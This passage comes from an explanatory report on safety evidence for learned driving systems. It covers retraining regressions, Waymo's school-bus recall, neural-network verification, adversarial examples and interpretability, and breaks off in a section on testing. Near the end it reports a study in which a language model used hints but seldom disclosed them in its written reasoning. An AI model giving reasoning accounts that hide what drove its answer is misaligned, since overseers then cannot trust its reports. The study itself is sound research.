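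Engineers can test these outputs against numerical limits. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a video model that also estimates distances, with an average relative error of 0.058. At 30 m that would be about 1.7 m, less than the 3.75 m margin in the emergency brake's detection requirement. But the 0.058 is also averaged over whole scenes, so a distant pedestrian has very little effect on it. The team would need the average and largest errors for pedestrians alone.

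A correct intermediate output also does not prove that the system used it. A network may draw a box around a pedestrian and still plan a path through the box. A simple program can catch that contradiction, which it could not do if the network output only steering. But the program cannot catch the error if the network misses the pedestrian in both outputs, which is likely when both depend on the same features.

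Written explanations have the same weakness. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests using the model's reasoning for safety checks during driving. Reinforcement learning improved the consistency between the model's reasoning and actions by 37%, so the two did not always match before that stage. Where the design allows it, testers can remove a pedestrian from the intermediate output, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the planned path changes. If the car still brakes, the planner is getting information about the pedestrian from somewhere else, and tests of the intermediate output have covered only part of what it uses.

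## Does an approval still hold after the system learns more?

Suppose the emergency brake passes its tests, an assessor accepts the safety case and the car goes on sale. The evidence describes one set of weights. A year later, drivers report that the detector misses people under open umbrellas, and the team wants to retrain it. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what data the team uses, who supplies the labels, and whether anyone tests the new weights before they control a car.

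| Case | What the assessor accepted | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | One set of weights on known hardware | The roads, the hardware and the software around the network |
| Periodic retraining by the developer | One tested version | Any of the weights, at every release |
| Retraining on the system's own labels | One version, trained on labels from people | Any of the weights, and what counts as a correct answer |
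| Online learning | Starting weights and a rule for changing them | The weights in each vehicle while it operates |

In the United States, no regulator approves a car's software before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, so the approval is in effect the company's decision to release a version of the software.

### A frozen model in an open world

Safety evidence is most likely to stay valid if the model is frozen, because every car runs the weights that the team tested. But a carmaker might switch to a cheaper processor that rounds numbers differently, and the detection score for a pedestrian could then drop from 0.501 to 0.499, below a threshold of 0.5. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not let a certification carry over automatically when the computing platform changes. The company first has to analyse the change and work out which assurance objectives to assess again.

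The streets also change. The National Academies describe many of the environments where autonomous systems work as open worlds, in which a system encounters new kinds of object even within its operational design domain. For example, a detector trained before electric scooters became common would encounter them even in the conditions specified for it, such as daylight and dry roads. In Finding 3-3, the National Academies therefore call for an "outer loop" in which the system detects novelties, and engineers then collect data and retrain it. For a new type of vehicle, the engineers would need new verification data as well as training data. They would also have to adapt the path planning, because a car that recognises a scooter may still expect it to move at walking pace.

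The loop depends on somebody noticing the scooter. The National Academies want every learned component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. Developers can measure its accuracy only on novelties they already have. According to Finding 3-7, nobody can check before deployment whether the data cover the ways future novelties will differ. Some evidence can therefore come only from operation, which is a good reason to keep the loop running after approval.

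The V-model relies on a fixed baseline. Engineers can repeat the V for each new version, so the model is compatible with frequent updates in principle, but each round takes time and money. If a full round of validation takes six months and the team wants to release every month, the team has to skip some tests and needs a reason to believe that those tests would still pass. For written code, trace links provide that reason by showing which tests a change affects.

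### How a small fix spreads through a network

A toy detector shows why retraining provides no such reason. It gives each object a score from two features, how upright the object is (u) and how round its top is (r), and reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 0.5:

score = u + w·r

The weight w starts at 0. After the umbrella complaints, the team retrains and w rises to 0.2.

| Object | u | r | Score before | Score after |
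|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90, detected | 0.90, detected |
| Person under an umbrella | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40, missed | 0.60, detected |
| Round road sign on a post | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35, ignored | 0.55, reported as a pedestrian |

The fix works, but the car now brakes for road signs, and unnecessary hard braking was the team's other hazard. Including images of signs in the new training data could have prevented this, but the team would have had to foresee that a fix for umbrellas could affect signs. Side effects are much harder to foresee in a real network, which has millions of such shared weights.

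Koopman and Wagner concluded in 2016 that even a minor fix to the training set would normally require complete revalidation. The rule is harsh, but the weights are opaque, so nobody can identify which behaviours a new training run has left unchanged.

In extreme cases a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They trained a small network on sums that include a one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then trained it on sums that include a two. After a single round of training on the second set, it no longer answered the first set properly. By default, training does not protect behaviour that the current examples don't exercise.

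Losses on a smaller scale can hide in an average. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of 100,000 test images and the retrained one misses 80. That looks like a 20% improvement. But the new detector may have fixed 80 of the old misses and added 60 new ones:

100 − 80 + 60 = 80

After an update, a car may miss a person it would previously have stopped for. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Sijie Yan et al., 2021) calls such errors negative flips and treats them separately from the overall error rate, because an update can lower that rate and still produce them.

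A supplier's update can also cause a large drop in accuracy. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, which is close to chance. The older GPT-3.5 got much better at the task over the same period. Chatbots differ greatly from pedestrian detectors, but a company that builds on someone else's network runs the same risk unless it keeps using the same version.

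Developers have several ways to limit forgetting. The simplest is to mix the old images with the new ones, which works as long as the team still has the old images. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) proposed elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_new + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new data, wᵢ is a weight, and wᵢ* is its value before retraining. Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Weights that mattered for the old task stay close to their old values, while the others can change. Yan and colleagues instead train the new network to match the old one, with extra emphasis on examples that the old one got right.

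These methods reduce regressions but don't eliminate them. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues cut negative flips by up to 40% when they updated a language model from Llama 1 to Llama 2, so at least 60% remained.

The team therefore also has to look for regressions. It can run both versions on the same images, list every flip and have a person examine each new miss. It can also install the new version in cars without letting it control anything, and record where it disagrees with the version that is driving. Each check gives the team some grounds for repeating only part of the validation. Koopman and Wagner's conclusion still holds, though, because neither check covers situations missing from both the images and the trial drives.

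### When the system labels its own training data

People cannot label every image that a fleet of cars records, so developers can let the existing model label them and train the next model on the result. In self-supervised learning, a hidden patch of an image provides a true target, but labels from the old model include that model's mistakes.

Suppose the fleet records 10,000 images of wheelchair users, 9,000 from the side and 1,000 from behind. The old detector finds 95% of the people seen from the side but 40% of those seen from behind, so it labels 600 of the rear views as empty road. Suppose also that, within each view, the new network cannot distinguish the images the old detector got right from those it got wrong. The new network then matches the old detector's labels most often by giving every image the most common label for its view.

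| View | Images | Old detector finds | New detector finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the side | 9,000 | 8,550 (95%) | 9,000 (100%) |
| From behind | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,950 (89.5%) | 9,000 (90%) |

The overall detection rate has gone up by half a percentage point, but the car no longer detects anyone in a wheelchair from behind. If the team also takes its test labels from the old detector, the test will count 600 of those 1,000 misses as correct. Real training is rarely this clear-cut, but repeated rounds of self-labelling can have a similar effect on a network.

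Discarding low-probability labels removes some errors, but not those where the old detector confidently treated a person seen from behind as empty road. A better source of labels is information the detector lacked at the time, such as a lidar measurement, or an image taken a second or two later when the person was 10 m away instead of 30 m. People should also check a random sample of images, including those where the detector reported nothing, since those contain the misses. The team should keep using human labels for the test set.

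### Online learning and NASA's F-15

Retraining at least produces a version the team can test before release. With online learning, the weights change during operation, so two cars that left the factory identical may behave differently a month later. An assessor can accept the starting weights, the rule for changing them and any limits on the changes, but not the behaviour that will result.

The National Academies recommend that components give calibrated probabilities, so that when a detector reports 99%, it is right 99% of the time. They also suggest a narrow form of learning after approval, in which the calibration is adjusted during operation as conditions change. Recalibration can change when the emergency brake is applied even if the network's weights stay frozen, because the written code compares the probability with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and recalibration lowers a pedestrian's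 score from 0.55 to 0.45, the car no longer brakes for that person.

A pilot may be unable to control an aircraft with a damaged tail, because it no longer responds to the controls as designed. In the 2000s, NASA added a neural network to a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, to address this problem. The network compared the aircraft's response with the intended one and adjusted its corrections during the flight.

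John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported the results of one series of tests in 2007. The engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail, and pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the network's adaptation. With adaptation, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch (nose up and down) but developed a tendency in roll towards pilot-induced oscillation, a hazard in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplify each other.

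That was an acceptable outcome for a research flight, because a test pilot could switch the network off and return to the conventional controls. The safety argument depended more on this fallback than on the learning. Bragg and Habli's argument for a system that keeps learning had the same structure, and required the system to be able to reach a fail-safe state. A passenger in the back of a driverless car can't take over, so the car would need an automatic fallback that works without the learned part.

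### Waymo's school-bus recall

Driverless cars already on the road receive changes as software releases, which can introduce faults. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, Waymo traces a fault to its release of 20 August 2025.

The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

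The recall shows that a change to one part of a system can alter the effect of an existing feature. Waymo does not mention machine learning in the report, so the recall is not evidence that a learned component failed. But a software release could also alter the effect of a frozen network by changing its inputs or the code that uses its outputs.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after another incident and judged it very likely that similar ones had already happened. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule. After what Waymo calls "successful validation", the correction reached the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

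Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the rollout. NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so they drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. Complete revalidation, which Koopman and Wagner would normally require, could have kept the faulty release on the road for longer, but a quick correction leaves less time to find out what else it changes.

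The Austin Independent School District had counted 19 illegal passes of its school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that it had made updates. In one of the five, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Waymo did not finish the rollout until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. On 24 November an official at the regulator asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

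Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is right, crash statistics would not have revealed this fault, because none of the incidents in the recall report had led to a collision. It is also unclear, after each release, how far the miles driven with earlier versions still count as evidence of safety.

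The violations continued after the correction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus, ahead of every other vehicle. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

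The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but according to its preliminary account, the car got past the point where the August fault would have appeared. The November correction stopped the software from putting the flow of traffic ahead of waiting for the bus, but this time a person's wrong answer led to the same violation. A team that validated the correction by replaying the autumn incidents would probably not have tested for this.

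By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026). Four of them were added over about two months that included the school holidays, compared with one and a half a week in the autumn. The numbers are small, but they suggest the correction helped.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the rollout was complete. Most incidents could fall after the correction even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the later period could cover most of a year.

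The rate is not public. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, reports that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. Although the inquiry is not a finding that the remedy failed, violations continued after a correction that had passed Waymo's own validation. A safety case that cited that validation as proof of a complete remedy would have been wrong.

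A company that lacks evidence for a new version can also restrict where and when the cars drive, which keeps them within conditions for which the old evidence is still valid. Waymo did this in 2026, when it recalled software that could let a car slow down and then enter standing water on faster roads. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while still developing the remedy, and that all affected vehicles had these interim changes by 20 April. Austin's school district was still asking for a similar restriction around school hours in January.

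### Approving changes in advance

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is avoiding the hardest of these cases for now. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, whose models stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. A frozen pedestrian detector is a learned system, while the F-15's network was a learning one. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first approvals will go only to models that stay fixed after deployment.

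The distinction helps an assessor determine whether there is a fixed system to test, but not how much to test when a developer replaces one learned model with another. A detector that the team replaces every month is always a learned system, but after a year the cars may run weights very different from the ones the assessor examined.

Medical regulators have gone further and let companies get some changes approved in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration calls this a predetermined change control plan, and issued final guidance for AI-based devices in December 2024. The plan must describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the company follows the approved plan, it can make those changes without a new application.

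For the emergency brake, such a plan might let the team add pedestrian images and retrain, provided the network design, camera and operational design domain stay the same. The plan could allow a release only if the miss rate in every scenario stays below its limit and a person has examined every new miss. Extending the brake to night driving would fall outside the plan and need a new approval.

This works better for umbrellas than for scooters, because the team knows about umbrellas and can write the test now, but it can't set a limit for a kind of vehicle that nobody has seen yet. A plan loose enough to cover everything new would contain few specifics to approve, so the outer loop will sometimes have to return to the assessor.

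Carmakers in countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules must also follow Regulation 156 on software updates. It requires them to run a management system for updates, track which software each vehicle has, and assess before each update whether it affects an approved system. If it does, they may need to extend the approval or obtain a new one. The regulation covers records and responsibilities, but manufacturers must work out for themselves which behaviours a retrained network might have lost. Under either arrangement, tests would have caught a release like Waymo's of August 2025 only if they included a stopped school bus that the new prediction method could mistake for one the car was blocking.

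## Can a trained neural network be proved safe or explained?

A proof would spare the emergency brake team much of the retesting that follows each change to the weights. Formal verification covers every input in a chosen set, rather than one image per test, and a program can repeat the proof after each retraining. The program only has to calculate with the weights, so it matters less here that people cannot read them.

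### Bounds and splits

The user of a verifier states a set of inputs and a property that the output must have. The verifier then tries to prove the property for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample. A very small network shows how this works:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), for x between −1 and 1

The network has two units, each of which replaces negative numbers with 0, an operation called a ReLU. The property that y never exceeds 1.5 is true, because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1.

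The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, calculates the range of each unit separately. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the calculated range for their sum is 0 to 2, and the proof fails. That range includes the case where both units equal 1, which is impossible because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

Splitting the inputs at x = 0 fixes this. When x is negative or zero, the first unit is 0 and the second is at most 1. When x is positive or zero, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 1. So y is at most 1 in both halves, which proves the property.

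Many modern verifiers avoid some splits by using sloping lines as bounds. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Applied to both units, this gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, because these bounds keep track of how each unit depends on the input. The proof succeeds without a split.

Larger networks usually need splits as well. Any unit whose input could be positive or negative may have to be split into two cases, and n such units can produce 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Real cases are often much easier than the worst one, because fixing the signs of a few units' inputs narrows the ranges of the others until each has only one possible sign.

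### ACAS Xu and the Reluplex proofs

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five possible instructions: turn weakly left, strongly left, weakly right or strongly right, or carry on because there is no conflict.

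Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks could still fail on inputs between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues therefore specified properties such as "if the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never reports that there is no conflict", with exact numerical ranges for the inputs. They proved two such properties for all 42 networks they checked.

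Other properties took much longer to prove. One limited the score for "no conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. The program proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. Still, the program often needed to split on only about a tenth of the units.

Another property failed on 35 networks. The researchers later judged that behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction. The proof attempt had exposed a problem with the requirement rather than the networks. Such a finding is useful to a safety team, but a person still had to judge whether the behaviour was acceptable.

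### What verifiers could do in 2026

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of just under two minutes per property. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the competition.

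A property counts as settled if it is either proved or refuted by a counterexample. The total consists of 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, so more than a third of the settled properties were false. The table shows the winner's results on six sets of problems.

| Network | Number of weights | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable instructions in given encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
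| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after small changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same answer after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor robot vision | 0.5–7.4 million | Same answer after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
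| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. The winner proved every property tested on VGG-16, a network with 138 million weights, but fewer than two thirds of those for transformers a thousand times smaller. Transformers, the design behind most language models and many new driving models, multiply varying quantities together, which makes tight bounds harder to find. The transformer tests also left out properties that a basic method could prove easily. They allowed 100 seconds per problem, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16.

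The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to driving. The networks classified small photographs of German road signs, and there were 45 properties to check, one for each of five sizes of change to each of nine photographs. The winner found a change that broke the property in 36 cases, and no tool proved any of the other nine. These were compact networks designed for limited hardware, so the result may not carry over to the larger networks in cars.

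A verifier is software and can be wrong. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but ACT received ten penalties on other problems for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The designers of the transformer set had also removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof there. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that another program can check. This would also help safety assessors, who could then trust a small checker instead of a large verifier.

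Verifiers have also become easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it came second, settling 3,108 problems with no penalties.

A proof may also not hold for the network as it actually runs, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while a computer rounds at every step. Some counterexamples broke a property in the verifier's arithmetic but fell short of breaking it by up to 0.0001 on the reference computer. The organisers gave these full points but did not count them against a tool that had reported a proof. For the emergency brake, the team would have to verify the network as the car's processor calculates it, or include the largest possible rounding error in the bounds.

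### Collisions despite proofs about the networks

The ACAS Xu proofs cover one instruction at a time, but an aircraft follows a series of them, and each turn changes the inputs to the next decision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed this closed loop by working backwards from collisions. It found collisions even though it assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that respond at once, and an intruder that only flies straight. In one trace, the networks advise a weak right turn and then a strong one while the distance between the aircraft falls by more than half in eleven seconds.

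The earlier proofs were still valid, but they showed only that individual instructions met certain requirements, which were not enough to keep the aircraft apart. If a safety case had used these proofs to claim that the aircraft would avoid collisions, better verification of each network could not have closed the gap in its argument.

Closed-loop verification includes the vehicle's movement. The verifier starts with a small range of states, bounds the network's possible commands, bounds the states that can follow, and repeats. Take a braking car that is 30.0 to 30.6 m from an obstacle and travelling at 15.0 to 15.3 m/s. If its slowing can be anything from 2.53 to 7.93 m/s², then after one step of 0.05 seconds its speed is between

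15.0 − 7.93 × 0.05 = 14.60 m/s and 15.3 − 2.53 × 0.05 = 15.17 m/s

The range of possible speeds has grown from 0.3 to 0.57 m/s in a single step. After many such steps, it may include speeds that imply crashes that could never happen. The verifier therefore needs tight bounds on the braking command, which are hard to get when the command depends on a camera image.

### An emergency brake with a camera

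Those figures come from a research benchmark for automatic emergency braking, in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses how hard to brake, twenty times a second. Because no formula describes what a camera will record, researchers replace the camera with another network, called a surrogate, which generates an image for any distance.

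In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) divided all starting distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. They first simulated many drives from each cell to look for a crash. If they found none, they tried to prove that every drive from that cell was safe for every image the surrogate could generate.

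| Surrogate and method | Proved safe | Crash found | Unsettled | Computing time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale images, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour images, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new method settled every greyscale cell and proved 3,867 more of them safe than the earlier method had. A forward calculation, which follows the car step by step from its starting cell, proved 2,208 of these safe, and a calculation that also works backwards from a crash proved another 1,105. Tighter bounds and further splits settled nearly all the rest. Nearly all the unsettled colour cells are ones the researchers have not analysed yet.

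Crashes occur in more than a third of the cells, mostly because the obstacle is too close for the car to stop in time. The simulated car can slow by at most 7.93 m/s², so at a speed v it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. In about 32% of the combinations of distance and speed, the obstacle is closer than that, and even a perfect detector could not prevent a crash. The map of cells where the car always stops is more useful than the share of cells with crashes, because a team could derive operating limits from it.

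The proof applies to the surrogate, and Akinwande and colleagues say that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera. Their colour surrogate is more faithful than the earlier one, scoring 0.823 against 0.489 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. But they trained and tested it on simulated images, and it can produce only the kinds of variation its designers built in. If a wet road produces a reflection that the surrogate cannot generate, the proof does not cover it.

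The images are also only 32 by 32 pixels. With the 90-degree camera assumed earlier for the emergency brake, a pedestrian 30 m away would be a third of a pixel wide. The benchmark's obstacle is a vehicle, which is easier to see, but a real pedestrian detector needs far more pixels and a much larger network.

Accuracy and ease of proof can also conflict. Akinwande and colleagues compared three networks that a car could use to estimate the distance, allowing about ten GPU-hours for each. They could verify 120 cells with a small network of an older type, but only ten with a transformer-style network of 1.73 million weights. The transformer-style network was more accurate, with an average error of 17 cm compared with 38 cm for the small one.

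Choosing splits more carefully may reduce the computation needed for verification. In a system without a camera, a verifier can simply split the widest range of states. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, this works less well with images, because distance and speed affect the pixels differently. The paper's method therefore chooses splits by their effect on the controller's action.

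### No formula for a pedestrian

For ACAS Xu, "directly ahead" is a range of angles, so a researcher can write it as an inequality. The input to a pedestrian detector is millions of brightness values, and nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. The National Academies describe the same difficulty for a car in an image. The lack of such a formula limits verification more fundamentally than computing time does, since a faster verifier still needs a property to prove.

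A surrogate avoids the problem by defining an image as showing an obstacle at 20 m if the surrogate generated it for that distance. In effect, the specification is then another trained network, and someone has to show that it is correct.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave a system's camera and neural network out of the proof because they consider it infeasible to prove anything strong about the two together. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. They first check that the rest of the system is safe if the network's estimates are perfect. A program then works backwards from the aircraft leaving the taxiway to calculate which sequences of estimates still guarantee that it stays on.

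For the emergency brake, the resulting condition might be that the detector reports the pedestrian in at least one of the six images between 30 m and 26.25 m, provided the decision module remembers a detection. The team can prove that the car stops if this condition holds. They still have to check whether it holds on real roads, either through testing or with a component that checks the detector's outputs while the car drives. The team now knows what to test, and missing the pedestrian in a single image is no longer automatically a failure.

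### Adversarial examples

Most proofs about image networks start from one labelled image and concern whether small changes to it could alter the network's answer, so nobody has to define a pedestrian. Image networks can be surprisingly sensitive to such changes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to notice, so that the network gets it wrong.

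A simple calculation shows how tiny changes add up. Suppose a detector multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image by a weight and adds the results, and that the weights have an average size of 0.01. An attacker changes every value by 1/255, one step of brightness, in whichever direction lowers the score. The total change is

3,072 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.12

A score of 0.55 falls to 0.43, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 no longer reports the pedestrian. Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because its effects would mostly cancel out.

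Stickers and other alterations to real objects have also fooled vision systems, according to the National Academies, so attackers don't need access to the image file. The Academies add that researchers had not raised accuracy under attack much above 70% on a well-known benchmark.

### What a robustness certificate covers

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size alters the answer. If x is the original image and ε is the limit, it usually states that

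for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than ε, the network gives x′ the same label as x

Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier, but this reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that sort small images into ten classes. One network was right on 83.5% of the test images, and the verifier could certify correct answers on 66.0% for pixel changes of up to 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255 (about 3% of the range from black to white), was right on 57.2%, and the verifier could certify correct answers on 35.5%.

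Many ordinary changes to a street scene fall outside these limits. If a black edge against a white wall moves by one pixel, some pixels switch between black and white. A sticker changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount. Rain, an open umbrella or a person turning sideways may change thousands of pixels by more than 3%.

Researchers can instead prove robustness to physical changes, but the proofs tend to cover very small ones. The indoor robot vision problems in the table concern real camera movement, with example limits of 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller than the movements of a car's camera whenever the car drives over a joint in the road.

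Each certificate also covers only one image and similar ones, so the 18 proofs for VGG-16 are not evidence about other photographs. With enough computing power, the car could calculate a certificate for each new image while driving, but it would not know the correct label. If the network wrongly labelled an image "empty road", the certificate would only prove that the network makes the same mistake on similar images.

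The National Academies concluded that these methods cover highly restrictive kinds of change, do not scale to large networks, and leave verification dependent on testing. The VGG-16 proofs show that some large networks can now be verified, but still only against highly restrictive kinds of change. A certificate is good evidence that a network will withstand faint digital tampering and sensor noise, provided the team can show that the noise stays below the certified limit, but it is weak evidence that the car will detect a pedestrian.

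### Explanations as evidence

Interpretability research studies what a network's calculations represent. If engineers could show that the detector responds to people and not to zebra crossings, they would regain some of the assurance that code review gives for a written program. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint project of EASA and the flight-software company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) examined whether explanation methods could fill gaps in the assurance of learned components. They warn that authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" in different and sometimes conflicting senses. For a safety case, the important distinction is between explanations that merely look plausible to people and faithful ones, which describe what actually determines the output.

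A saliency map colours the parts of an image that appear to influence the output most. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski et al., 2017) presents such maps for an NVIDIA network that had learned to steer from recorded driving. The maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars, although nobody had labelled any of these for the network.

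They then tested the maps by shifting parts of each image sideways. Shifting only the highlighted parts changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and shifting everything else had much less effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted areas influenced the steering, but it does not show that the network would respond correctly to an unusual object or that the map would be right in every scene.

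Other saliency methods have failed more basic tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. A faithful map should change drastically, because this erases what the network learned. Some methods' maps did, but others barely changed. Those maps mostly traced the edges in the image, and a reviewer would have found them convincing because people also look at outlines.

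A concept probe is a simple model trained to predict something meaningful, such as whether a vehicle is turning, from the numbers inside a network. In *Words in Motion* (2024), Taş and Wagner found that simple probes could read features such as speed and direction from networks that forecast the movement of traffic. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Taş and Wagner therefore also altered the internal numbers in ways that corresponded to these features, and the forecasts changed accordingly.

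Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal parts of a network that produce a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon and colleagues, 2025) examines two models that control robot arms from images and written instructions. It identifies directions in the models' internal activations that are related to concepts such as speed and direction of movement. Strengthening these activations changed how the arm moved, in simulation and on a real robot, without retraining the models.

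Such interventions are stronger evidence than a picture, because the researchers predict an effect and can be proved wrong. But they explain only a few features in models with billions of weights. Even after researchers find a "fast" direction, other things may also make the arm move fast, and a safety engineer usually needs to rule them out.

Explanations in words are the easiest to read but may be the least reliable. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested language models on questions that came with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not a driving model, but driving models that write out their reasons are built on similar technology, so a developer would need to run the same kind of test on them before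 using those reasons as evidence.

For the pedestrian detector, explanation methods are most useful for finding faults. Suppose a saliency map highlights zebra stripes in several images. The team can erase the stripes, leave the person and run the detector again. If it misses the person, the team has found a fault, whether or not the map is faithful in general. If the map highlights the person in a thousand images, the team has learned much less, because the detector may still depend on the stripes in the next one. No one has a measure of how much of a network's behaviour a set of explanations covers, and the team would have to repeat the analysis after each retraining.

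## Can testing supply the missing evidence?

Proofs about image networks cover narrow properties, and explanations are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Most of the safety evidence for a learned system therefore has to come from running it in simulation, on a track or on the road, and counting failures. The amount of testing needed depends on how rare those failures must be.

### The rule of three

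Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a catastrophic failure in every hour of driving, and that the hours are independent of one another. The chance of driving n hours without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

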